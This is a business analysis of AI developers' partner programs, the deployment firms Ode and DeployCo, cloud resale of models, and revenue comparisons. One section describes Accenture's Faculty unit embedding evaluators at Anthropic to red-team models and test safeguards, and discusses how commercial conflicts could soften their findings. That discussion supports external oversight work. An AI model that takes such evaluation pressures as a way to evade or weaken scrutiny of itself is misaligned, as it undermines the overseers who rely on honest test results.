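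Bain gave its staff training, expert support and regular surveys, and now uses that rollout as an example when advising clients. Anthropic also reported productivity gains of 30 to 50 percent on several client projects involving old, poorly documented code. If that means output per engineer, a rewrite that used to take a year would take eight or nine months. Anthropic didn't name the clients or explain how Bain measured the gains.

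OpenAI's channel chief, Colleen Kapase, named Bain, McKinsey and BCG as advisory firms that were "getting deep with us" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*). Chuck Whitten, who heads Bain's digital practices, described the firm's partnership with OpenAI as long-standing. Neither gave Bain's tier.

Bain's work with SpaceX is newer and seems narrower. In its statement on software development for SpaceXSI, Bain argued that business leaders as well as engineers should make the decisions. Bain had already used Claude on clients' old code, so the two partnerships cover some of the same work.

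If the insurer asks Bain which model to buy, it gets an adviser that knows and does business with all three developers. This is better than asking a firm tied to one developer, but Bain isn't equally invested in the three. Its whole staff has Claude, and it has to keep 1,000 people certified to hold its rank with Anthropic. Bain also gives its employees other AI tools, so they can compare Claude with them. The insurer should still ask which models the proposed team has put into production for other clients.

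### EPAM's certified staff and its place with SpaceX

EPAM announced a multiyear partnership with Anthropic in May. By June, more than 20,000 of its employees had taken Anthropic's training and about 1,600 were certified, its strategy chief, Elaina Shekhter, told CRN. Anthropic had just reported a little over 10,000 certified people across its network, so EPAM accounted for nearly one in six.

EPAM aims to have more than 10,000 Claude-certified architects, over six times the June figure. It also expected another 200 "black belts" by the end of the year, a title that seems to mark deeper expertise. In June, it had about a dozen employees with some training but no certification for every certified one, so it had plenty of candidates. Giving 10,000 architects enough Claude work to keep their skills fresh may be harder than certifying them.

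EPAM had 1,600 certified people, which meets the certification requirement for Global Premier if at least 1,000 of them were active. EPAM's tier isn't public, and the other requirements may be harder to meet. Anthropic counts only customers using Claude, while EPAM's roughly 650 AI programs at scale cover its AI work in general.

In October, Kovar listed EPAM among the solution providers in SpaceX's program. Shekhter had said in June that AI software development tools were among EPAM's biggest opportunities, and SpaceX's coding tool, Grok Build, fits that business. EPAM's engineers could use Claude on one client's code and Grok Build on another's. They could also use Claude inside Grok Build, which would make it hard to assign the project to one vendor.

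### Why firms join several programs, and what it costs them

Consultancies join several programs because their clients use several models. If Accenture worked only with OpenAI, it would have to turn down a bank that had already chosen Claude, or learn Claude after winning the contract. Members also get access to the vendor's salespeople and money. Haranas reported that OpenAI's partners get early access to new features of Codex and ChatGPT Work. A consultancy with early access from two vendors can tell an insurer to wait a month before committing to either.

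None of the three developers is known to demand exclusivity. Anthropic's agreement allows partners to join competing programs, and OpenAI and SpaceX have both publicly named Bain as a partner. In Anthropic's directory, the consultancy deepsense.ai advertised that it worked with OpenAI. Eliza itself chose to build only on OpenAI's technology.

The cost of certifying staff is mostly their time. Suppose a consultant needs three days to prepare for and take a vendor's exam, and would otherwise bill clients $2,000 a day. Certifying the ten people needed for Anthropic's Select tier would cost a firm $60,000 in lost fees. Certifying the hundred needed for Preferred would cost $600,000, and the thousand for Global Premier $6 million. Exam fees would be extra.

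OpenAI and SpaceX publish no such numbers. If both required three days of training for each of ten people, the hypothetical 150-person consultancy would spend $180,000 to join all three programs at the lowest tier. The same ten people could earn all the credentials.

Keeping those credentials useful is harder, because of Anthropic's 90-day rule. If three of the ten spend four months on a Codex project and don't use Claude, the firm is three short of the Select requirement, though it won't lose its rank immediately. A consultancy with thousands of certified staff can assign some to each vendor and keep others in reserve, but a small firm may have to choose between keeping its rank and giving a client's project the best staffing.

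Giving everyone Claude for office work would largely solve that problem if Anthropic counts internal use, because a consultant on a Codex project could remain active by using Claude to prepare a presentation. The staff rollouts at the big consultancies have this benefit, though the firms probably have larger reasons for them.

### Employees who use Claude and consultants who deploy it

Anthropic's biggest partner headcounts measure how many employees can use Claude in their own work. Deloitte's rollout covers 470,000 people, Cognizant's about 350,000 and KPMG's 276,000. Together that is almost 1.1 million, more than seven times the number of certified people in Anthropic's entire network at the end of September, which was about 150,000.

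The 470,000 figure includes any Deloitte tax adviser who uses Claude to summarise a new regulation. To connect Claude to its claims database, the insurer instead needs engineers who know the model and the software around it, and the rollout figure doesn't show how many of those engineers Deloitte has. The number of certified staff is a somewhat better guide, although some of them will have passed only the exam on everyday use.

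The early figures from Bain also suggest that access to AI tools doesn't guarantee use. Insight Enterprises told EconoTimes that its internal AI rollout reached more than 90 percent of its workforce and brought significant productivity gains. A customer would want to know how many of those employees use the tools every week and what Insight counted as a gain.

Still, rollouts can make a consultancy better at its job. Corfield calls a partner's own use "customer-zero" work and told Millward that it was giving partners good references. A firm that has given an AI model to 300,000 people has had to decide which confidential files the model may open and what to do about employees who ignore it, and the insurer will face the same problems. The rollout also makes the consultancy a large customer of the vendor whose product it recommends.

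Anthropic (2025) said the 30,000 Accenture professionals due to train on Claude would include engineers who install it at clients' offices. Separately, tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code for their own work, which Anthropic called its largest deployment ever. The two companies also set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice devoted to Claude with its own staff and sales effort.

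### Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic's models

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture for a very different job, as the first outside company to place evaluators inside Anthropic (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse.

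Third-party evaluators usually examine a model from outside the company, but embedded evaluators will have about as much access as an employee. They can watch a model during training, follow release decisions, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic wants them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and says they can report incidents and inform the public about risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

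Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) linked the partnership to growing pressure on AI developers from regulators, companies and researchers. At $200 million a year each, the spending could support a large team. But it isn't guaranteed, and because the money is for building capacity in the field, some of it may not go toward testing Claude.

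Accenture has several reasons to want Claude to do well. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and Accenture earns fees from installing Claude for clients. Accenture is also Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. US rules forbid most business partnerships between a financial auditor and the company it audits, because outsiders couldn't trust the result.

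Suppose a Faculty evaluator finds that a new model leaks confidential data in one of every fifty tests, a week before Accenture's Claude practice is due to sign a contract with a large bank. Accenture could lose the contract if the finding is published, so even an honest evaluator may feel pressure to rerun the tests or describe the problem more gently. Accenture's consultants could also gain an advantage if the evaluators tell them about an unreleased model's weaknesses before competitors find out.

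The companies' stated safeguards partly address this. Faculty does the evaluation work and a separate business group sells Claude projects, but Accenture owns both. Close access should make it harder for Anthropic to hide a problem from the evaluators. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so it can't use Accenture's approval as an excuse if something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Evaluators would be much less useful to the public if they needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

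Accenture has reasons to be strict. It is also an OpenAI partner, so it could sell clients something else if Claude proved unsafe, and approving a dangerous model would damage its reputation with customers. Its experience with business customers may help it find failures that a research lab would miss, such as an agent that pays the same invoice twice.

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding for evaluators and is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. With such funding, Anthropic would no longer pay its evaluator, but Accenture would still earn money from deploying Claude. Removing that conflict too would require an evaluator with no Claude business, or a second evaluator to check Accenture's work.

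## The developers' own deployment firms and the cloud providers

The insurer could get Claude or ChatGPT into daily use without hiring an independent partner. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a services firm whose engineers build systems at customers' offices. The insurer could also buy access to the model from the cloud provider that already stores its claims database.

### Ode

Anthropic announced on 4 May 2026 that it was starting a services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic had invited those firms into its partner network less than two months earlier.

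Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the company's name, Ode with Anthropic, on 15 July. The investors are the companies named in May, along with Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green & Partners, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Together they committed about $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in around $300 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic's share is three times what it promised its partner network for 2026, though Ode may take years to spend the money.

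Ode started by buying Fractional AI, a small engineering firm, in May. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer, and engineers from Anthropic joined them. Fractional ended an eleven-month partnership with OpenAI when the sale closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*.

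Ode sends small teams of senior engineers into a company to find where AI would help and then build the system. In *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, Dina (2026) described its approach as "Claude-first", meaning it uses other developers' models where Claude doesn't suit the job. Estimates of its size range from about 100 to 160 engineers. Ode was hiring throughout the summer, so the higher number may be more recent.

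At the launch, Anthropic's Garvan Doyle said Ode was built for mid-size companies. Many of its first customers are likely to be companies its investors own, since private equity firms such as Blackstone buy companies and try to make them more profitable. One is Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. Ode's engineers work there in groups of three on a "digital doorman", software that recognises familiar faces at the door and sends alerts about packages. Parekh reported that Chamberlain now expects $500 million a year from this business by 2030, up from an earlier projection of at most $160 million. Because Chamberlain's owner also owns part of Ode, the forecast is weak evidence of what a customer without such ties would gain. Ode's engineers are also mapping how auditors work at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, so agents can take over some of the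 steps.

### Why Ode bought Casper Studios

In August, Ode bought Casper Studios, a consultancy with about a dozen technical consultants. The State of AI, citing The Information, named Netflix and Pepsi among Casper's past clients. CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* reports that Casper had announced in June that it had reached the Select tier of Anthropic's partner network. Select requires ten certified people, so if Casper met the published minimum, nearly everyone at the firm must have passed an exam.

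Ode builds custom systems for a customer's hardest problems, while Casper takes on a larger number of smaller jobs. Casper connects Claude to programs the staff already use and writes "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. At the insurer, Ode's engineers might build the claims system, and Casper's might then set up Claude for the lawyers, the call centre and the finance department.

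Ode and Casper had already worked together for Sphera, which makes software for managing operations. Ode built an internal tool that it says cut bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70 percent, though it gave no starting figure. Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Both worked in the same Claude Code setup, so each team could use the other's tools. Neither firm disclosed the acquisition price.

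The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that by November, Ode wanted customers to pay it for results. Suppose Ode built the insurer's claims system for no fee and took a quarter of the savings for three years. If the system saved $1 million a year, Ode would collect $750,000, slightly more than the integrator's $700,000 fee. Ode would have to pay its engineers long before most of that money arrived. It could manage that with $1.5 billion behind it, but a ten-person consultancy would struggle to make the same offer. Ode and the insurer would also have to agree on what the claims department would have cost without the system. The Information found that such ventures were still working out how to charge.

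### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI announced its own services business, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), on 11 May, a week after Anthropic. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion from investors. OpenAI owns a majority stake and controls the company (OpenAI, 2026), while Hellman & Friedman describes Ode as a standalone company.

The investment firm TPG leads DeployCo's group of 19 outside backers. Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-leads, and the others include SoftBank Corp., the Spanish bank BBVA and Goldman Sachs, which also invested in Ode. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested too, so they will earn something from DeployCo's success even when it wins a project they wanted. Bain & Company now has both a financial interest in OpenAI's services business and the top rank with Anthropic, and the insurer should know about both if it asks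 Bain & Company which model to buy.

DeployCo also grew through acquisitions. Buying Tomoro, a consultancy that had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic, was to add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July, DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, the data company that made forward-deployed engineers famous. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would give DeployCo "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its own engineers.

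A project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and DeployCo choose a few tasks, and the engineers then build and test systems for those tasks on site. OpenAI's existing teams usually place one to five engineers with a customer for a few months to several years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

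The most detailed example is BBVA, whose staff had spent months on a credit risk analysis tool when an OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. BBVA has a reason to praise the work because it is an investor in DeployCo, but a bank also has good reasons not to exaggerate the accuracy of its credit tools. One answer in five is still wrong, so the bank would need people to check the results.

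DeployCo's financial backers and consultancies own or sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, all potential customers. If it had 300 engineers in teams of three, it could work with 100 customers at once, or about 5 percent of those businesses. When 赵 wrote, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies with a long relationship with OpenAI, which partners also want to work with.

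### Galatiq and SpaceX's own engineers

SpaceX has not announced an equivalent of Ode or DeployCo. It trains partners' engineers instead.

Galatiq, an Austin company that started in 2026, is the closest thing to a dedicated Grok services firm. It places engineers inside large companies to build agents that run on Grok, and promises to take them from trial to daily use in weeks. Galatiq (2026) announced in June, four months before SpaceX's partner program, that it already had Fortune 500 customers in retail, finance and industry, but named none of them. Galatiq could make a credible bid for the insurer's claims project because its technology chief, Barric Reed, previously led AI work for banks and insurers at BCG X, the technology arm of the consultancy BCG.

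Galatiq calls itself "purpose-built" for SpaceX's AI, but it did not mention any investment from SpaceX in its announcement. If it is independent, SpaceX gets a specialist firm without paying its staff, and Galatiq carries most of the risk if companies don't adopt Grok.

SpaceX employs some engineers who work directly with customers. IT-Online described openings for people to connect Grok models to the systems of US federal agencies, including classified systems cut off from the internet. X, the social network in SpaceX's AI business, has advertised for a forward-deployed engineer to help companies use its data. Neither job involves installing Grok at an ordinary business such as an insurer, so for now SpaceX's partners have less reason to fear competition from their vendor than Anthropic's or OpenAI's partners do.

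### Do the developers' engineers take work from partners?

Partners worry that a developer's services firm will take the most profitable projects and leave them the routine work. The firm can promise customers close contact with the people who build the model. OpenAI says DeployCo's engineers will be able to design systems for capabilities it has not yet released, which an ordinary partner can do only if OpenAI shares its plans. The services firms also compete for senior engineers. A consultancy may pay to train an engineer and then lose them to Ode.

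Deal registration makes this more delicate, because the integrator tells Anthropic about a promising customer. Registration usually protects the integrator from competition by the vendor's own salespeople. Ode is a separate company in which Anthropic has invested $300 million, so an integrator would want to know whether that protection also applies to Ode.

Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, denied that the company's investment in such engineers takes anything from partners. "We're a small organization from a head count perspective," he told Millward (2026) in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, adding that the goal was to grow through partners. This explains well why Anthropic needs partners, but it is less reassuring about Ode, which has its own staff and money and can grow even if Anthropic stays small.

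Ode's present size is a better argument. Its 160 engineers make up about 53 teams of three. If each team finished three four-month projects a year, Ode would complete about 160 a year. Anthropic already had more than 500 customers spending over $1 million a year, and Ode is also aiming at smaller companies, so most of the work would still go to other firms. That could change, because at $300,000 per engineer per year, $1.5 billion would pay for 1,000 engineers for five years, even without any revenue from customers.

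Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the California solution provider Trace3, goes further than Corfield. He thinks vendors' engineers bring partners more work, and he called the engineers "a demand driver" for the whole channel. In his view, a few vendor engineers can help a customer build a first version and discover what AI is good for. The customer then needs a company like Trace3 to extend it across the business and combine it with other vendors' products. He also argued that solution providers with strong engineering teams were doing this kind of work first, because they already had people who knew each customer well.

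Whether he is right depends on what would have happened without the vendor. Suppose Ode designs and builds the insurer's claims system for $400,000, and the integrator does the remaining $300,000 of work. The insurer then pays the integrator another $900,000 to extend the system to car, home and travel insurance, bringing the integrator's total to $1.2 million. Without Ode, the integrator would have had to get the stalled trial moving by itself, but could then have earned the whole $1.6 million. It would have been better off that way only if its chance of getting the trial moving was above 75 percent. In this example the integrator already knew the insurer and had found the project, so it might well have managed alone. A partner with no contacts at a company has more to gain from the vendor going in first.

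The purchase of Casper weakens Olzak's argument. Casper specialises in spreading Claude through a company after the first project, which is close to the follow-on work Olzak expects partners to get. Rodney Zemmel, a Blackstone executive on Ode's board, said few firms could take a company from one custom build to AI throughout the business, and presented the combined firm as one that could. Ode evidently wants some of this work, though Casper's dozen consultants won't take much of it from partners.

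Olzak also isn't neutral. Trace3 announced a partnership with Anthropic in August. Apollo's funds own Trace3, and Apollo has a stake in Ode, so it can profit whichever of the two gets a project. Olzak may still be right, since Trace3 depends on such projects and would notice if they disappeared.

Partners who openly disagree with him are hard to find. Partners that hope for customer introductions from Anthropic have little to gain by criticising it in the trade press, so their silence is weak evidence that they are content. The harsher comments come from outside the programs. The Next Web called Ode a bet against consultancies, and reported that in June Accenture's shares had their worst day ever because investors feared AI would take its work. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has warned chief executives that AI developers will absorb their data and eventually compete with them. Karp has a commercial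 interest in this warning, because Palantir sells its own engineers and software as protection against that risk.

There are also few public cases of a developer's firm and a partner working for the same customer. Sphera is one, since Casper was already in Anthropic's network when it announced its work there with Ode. One of the two firms later bought the other. OpenAI and IBM are trying another arrangement. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reported in August that IBM would add OpenAI's models and forward-deployed engineers trained by OpenAI to its consulting business. IBM keeps the relationship with the customer, and OpenAI supplies the expertise. This seems better for a partner than waiting for follow-on work, but OpenAI can't give every small consultancy the attention it gives IBM.

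### Buying a model through a cloud provider

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. If the insurer keeps its claims database with Amazon's AWS, it can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and the usage normally appears on its AWS bill. AWS keeps a share of the payment and passes the rest to Anthropic.

For the insurer, this can save months, because its lawyers have already approved the contract with AWS and its security team knows how to control access there. Large companies also often agree to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount. If model usage counts toward that minimum, the insurer may be able to pay for Claude with money it has already committed.

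The integrator still gets its project fee. It may also earn a reward from AWS for increasing the insurer's use of AWS, or referral credit from Anthropic. A sale through AWS might qualify for only one of these, so the integrator should check with both companies before the insurer signs.

Each of the three largest clouds sells Claude, and OpenAI has expanded beyond Microsoft, long its main cloud partner:

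| Cloud provider | Where customers get Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Models through Bedrock |
| Google Cloud | Google's Agent Platform | Joint sales partnership and marketplace |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Foundry | Models through Microsoft's cloud |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) is the source for the services for Claude. OpenAI's arrangement with Google is less clear, because a marketplace can sell ChatGPT subscriptions without offering the models to programmers. Haranas reported that Brian Kane, who leads OpenAI's side, mentioned product, engineering, and "funding and incentives" among the areas his colleagues work on, so the arrangement probably involves more than a listing.

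SpaceX sells access to Grok on its own website. Scott Blahauvietz of Ahead described to Kovar a package that pairs SpaceX's coding tool with AWS's model, so the package isn't evidence that customers can also buy Grok through AWS.

Some customers who buy directly from Anthropic may still need an account with a cloud provider. In August, business customers who used Anthropic's most capable models had to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over several requests. An insurer might refuse this for medical reports. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. More than 100 customers and the three cloud providers helped develop it. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention. The system also covers Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which customers can buy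 directly from Anthropic.

### What the clouds pay partners

AWS, Microsoft and Google are spending "billions" on training partners and giving them incentives to build teams of forward-deployed engineers, according to Haranas. He didn't say how much each company is spending or over what period. Even $2 billion would be eight times the combined $250 million that Anthropic and OpenAI initially committed to their partner programs.

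The comparison is rough, because the cloud providers' money supports whatever their customers want to run, including the providers' own models. But some of it will help Anthropic and OpenAI. If AWS pays for ten of an integrator's engineers to learn to build agents on Bedrock, those engineers can use Claude on one project and an OpenAI model on the next. AWS earns money from the computing either way. Its channel chief told CRN there was no "one model to rule them all", a view that suits AWS commercially because it sells several models.

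A partner may therefore get more help from its cloud provider than from the developer of the model it installs. This gives a firm such as Innovative Solutions, which has committed to AWS and chooses a model for each job, a reason to treat the developer's program as an addition to its AWS business. The program still matters when a project depends on the details of one model or the partner needs a specialist from Anthropic or OpenAI.

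The cloud providers also have their own engineers. CRN listed Microsoft and AWS with OpenAI among the vendors that have invested in forward-deployed engineering businesses, and said the vendors present these businesses as complementary to partners. An AWS partner therefore has the same worry as an Anthropic partner, and could face engineers from both companies at one customer.

### Google's several interests in one sale

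A cloud provider can have several roles at once. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as has Amazon, according to Dataconomy. Google also sells Claude to its cloud customers, supplies computing power to Anthropic, and develops Gemini, which competes with Claude.

Suppose the insurer buys its $300,000 of Claude usage through Google, and Google keeps 20 percent, or $60,000. Anthropic receives $240,000 and might spend $100,000 of that on computing from Google. Google would then receive $160,000 in total, and its stake in Anthropic might also become more valuable. If the insurer chose Gemini at the same price, Google would receive the full $300,000 but would have to pay all of the model's development and running costs. These amounts are hypothetical, but they illustrate why Google can promote Gemini and still be content to sell Claude.

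A cloud's advice on models needs some checking because a Google salesperson might earn a bonus for selling Gemini, and an integrator might get a larger reward from Google for one model than for another. The insurer can test both models on the same old claims before it chooses.

Google also rents 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip. Elon Musk says Google wants more (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). SpaceX plans to let customers use competitors' models through its own product. In October, Musk announced that Grok Bot would be able to use whichever model suited a task, and Rakt (2026), in *Grok Bot*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 as an example. An employee at the insurer could then give Grok Bot a claims file and get an answer from Claude, possibly running on computers that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

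## The three programs side by side, and what their numbers measure

The table gives the latest figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, or reporters covering them, had published by early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | 12 March | Announced 14 June, opened 15 July | 22 October |
| Announced fund | $100 million for 2026 | $150 million to start, period not published | Not published |
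| Partner types | Service firms, with a separate directory for software vendors | Consultancies, resellers and software vendors | Transformation Partners (service firms) and Marketplace Partners (software vendors) |
| Tiers | Select, Preferred, Global Premier | Select, Advanced, Elite | Three for each partner type, names not published |
| Numerical requirements for tiers | Published | Not published | Not published |
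| Latest partner count | About 46,000 (2 October) or over 4,000 (30 September) | About 2,500 (18 November) | Over 130 (22 October) |
| What the count covers | 46,000 is probably registered firms; 4,000 is firms with certified staff | Firms that have joined, probably after OpenAI accepted them | Companies in the early-access phase |
| Training | Over 150,000 certified people | Nearly 300,000 badges, number of people not published | Engineers at more than 30 organisations, number of engineers not published |

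### Why the partner counts don't give a ranking

Each company counts firms at a different stage of joining, so the totals aren't directly comparable. The largest number in Anthropic's column is about 18 times the largest in OpenAI's and 350 times the largest in SpaceX's.

If the 150-person consultancy applied to all three programs, Anthropic's registered total would rise by one once the firm filled in the form. OpenAI's total would rise only if OpenAI accepted the application. SpaceX's figure of 130 would stay the same, because it describes an early-access phase that has ended. If one consultant then passed the Claude exam on everyday use, the firm would join the about 4,000 with certified staff, even if it hadn't yet installed anything for a customer.

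The training totals have the same problem. A consultant with two Claude certifications and six OpenAI badges adds one to Anthropic's count of people, two to its count of certifications and six to OpenAI's count of badges.

Anthropic has defined its network in two ways. Corfield counted every registered company when he spoke to Millward in August, but the figure in the October stock-market filing, which Haranas quoted, includes only organisations with certified staff.

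The fairest comparison is probably between those 4,000 firms and OpenAI's 2,500 partners. Anthropic's program gained about 20 certified firms a day from its launch to the end of September, and OpenAI's gained about 20 partners a day from its opening to mid-November. The similar rates are mostly a coincidence. About half of Anthropic's firms got their first certification in September, just before a promotion deadline. A firm is counted once one employee passes an exam, whereas OpenAI reviews each applicant.

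SpaceX's 130 companies joined during a trial before the program's public launch, and SpaceX has not published a newer total. It would be unfair to SpaceX to compare that number with Anthropic's total after more than six months of open registration.

### Money per partner

Dividing each fund by the number of partners gives very different results depending on which firms go into the calculation:

| Fund | Firms | Average per firm |
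|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $100 million | 42,000 registered in August | About $2,400 |
| Anthropic, $100 million | 2,000 with certified staff in August | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, $100 million | 4,000 with certified staff in September | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, $150 million | 2,500 partners in November | $60,000 |
| SpaceX, not published | Over 130 in early access | Not known |

OpenAI's average funding per firm appears to be 25 times Anthropic's if every registered firm is counted, but only slightly higher if Anthropic's average includes only the firms that had certified staff in August. A month later, twice as many firms had certified staff and the fund was the same size, so Anthropic's average had halved.

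Firms can't count on receiving any of these amounts, because the developers choose which projects and courses to pay for. Suppose Anthropic spent $60 million on its ten largest partners and divided the other $40 million evenly among 3,990 smaller ones. The large firms would get $6 million each and the small ones about $10,000. The average would still be $25,000, though no firm would have received close to that amount.

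Both funds are small next to the companies' sales. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, its $100 million fund equals about 13 hours of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, based on leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's $150 million fund equals about four days of that revenue. The size of either fund is therefore a poor guide to how much the company depends on its partners.

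### What earns a partner its rank

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Minimum number for each tier | Technical capability, no number published | Capability and engineers, no number published |
| Working systems | Minimum number of customers in production | Deployment experience, no number published | Experience and customer success, no number published |
| Customer references | Minimum number of public stories | Not published | Not published |
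| Sales | Referral credit, separate from the tier | Sales performance and co-selling count toward the tier | Not published |

The entries for SpaceX come from Kovar and the partner he interviewed.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in how they treat sales. Suppose an integrator persuades the insurer to buy another thousand licences, and most of them go unused. The sale could help the integrator's rank with OpenAI straight away, although poor deployment results might count against the integrator later. Anthropic would give the integrator referral credit at most.

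Anthropic's approach is better for the insurer, but it still rewards only advice to use Anthropic's product. If the integrator finds that ordinary software could sort most of the claims more cheaply than a language model, it gets no credit toward any tier for saying so. The same is probably true at OpenAI and SpaceX. The insurer can't reasonably expect a vendor to reward advice against its own product, so it should ask for that advice separately, perhaps for a fixed fee.

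None of the published requirements directly measures whether a partner's finished system is safe, secure or accurate. A customer who praises a system in a public story may not know that it has a security flaw.

Suppose two integrators each put a claims system into daily use. One spends six weeks checking the model's answers against 2,000 old claims and limits the model's access to the file it is working on. The other skips the checks and gives the model access to the whole archive. Each system counts once toward its integrator's production total. The careless integrator finishes six weeks earlier and can start on its next customer, so it may reach the next tier first.

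The developers pay some attention to quality. Corfield has talked about assessing partners' deployments, but Anthropic hasn't published a minimum score. Its professional exam for architects covers governance and evaluation, but no tier requires it, and passing it doesn't prove that a consultant did a particular project properly. OpenAI's cybersecurity specialization recognises partners' skill in that field. OpenAI hasn't said whether it inspects the systems they build. SpaceX's "customer metrics" might include security or accuracy, but the company hasn't defined them.

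Quality would be hard for a vendor to measure. The insurer won't let Anthropic read its claims files, and an error rate for claims can't be compared with one for computer code. But a vendor could ask each customer, without seeing confidential data, whether someone independent tested the system's security before launch and whether employees were still using it a year later. Customers who worry about data leaks would probably welcome a requirement for independent security testing.

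### How much businesses spend on Claude, GPT and Grok

Public data is too limited for a clean comparison of what businesses spend on the three companies' models. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, almost three times the $4.585 billion reported in Anthropic's IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). But OpenAI's total includes consumer subscriptions. PitchBook (2026) puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80 percent. If that held in 2025, businesses paid Anthropic about $3.7 billion. OpenAI would have earned the same amount from businesses if they provided 28 percent of its revenue.

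Anthropic then grew very quickly, taking in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Comparable figures for OpenAI aren't public. The company has filed its own offering document confidentially, and Parekh wrote in October that its share sale was now expected in 2027.

Accounting also affects the comparison because, as Futurum Group pointed out, Anthropic includes the cloud providers' cut in its revenue. If the insurer buys $300,000 of Claude through a provider that keeps 16 percent, Anthropic reports the full $300,000, while a company that recorded only its own share would report $252,000.

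OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules, because it sets the terms and delivers the service. Both companies can be right. In 2025, the cloud providers' fees were about $351 million, or 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue. In the first half of 2026, fees to channel partners were at least $2.7 billion, about a sixth of revenue, so the choice of method now makes a large difference.

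Surveys and payment records could avoid the accounting problem, but the available ones are old or partial. Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of companies' spending on models at 40 percent in a November 2025 survey cited by AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits when the company looks dominant. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* mentions data from Ramp, which handles businesses' card payments and bills, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI with businesses in May 2026.

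Ramp doesn't have Menlo's stake in the result, but it sees only its own customers' payments, so it could easily miss Claude usage billed through Amazon. Both datasets predate OpenAI's program, and Ramp's came only two months after Anthropic's program began. They may help show who was ahead in those months, but not what the partner programs achieved.

There is even less evidence for Grok. SpaceX publishes the number of paying Grok Bot users but not how many companies they work for. SpaceXSI wrote that partners were already helping customers "from startups to Fortune 20 companies", but didn't name or count them. The AI division's revenue is weak evidence because so much of it is rent. Cursor's $608 million in seven weeks is the best indication that businesses pay SpaceX for AI software, but many of those businesses were customers before SpaceX bought Cursor.

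### Revenue through partners in the filings

Anthropic's filing has the most information about sales through other companies, but those companies are mainly cloud providers. According to 龙, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47 percent, came through Amazon and Google, up from 11 percent in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024.

Based on those percentages, Anthropic's direct sales outside the two clouds also grew roughly ninefold, from about $260 million in 2024 to $2.4 billion in 2025, while sales through the clouds grew more than seventeenfold. Anthropic told investors that the clouds' sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that would be hard for one organisation to match.

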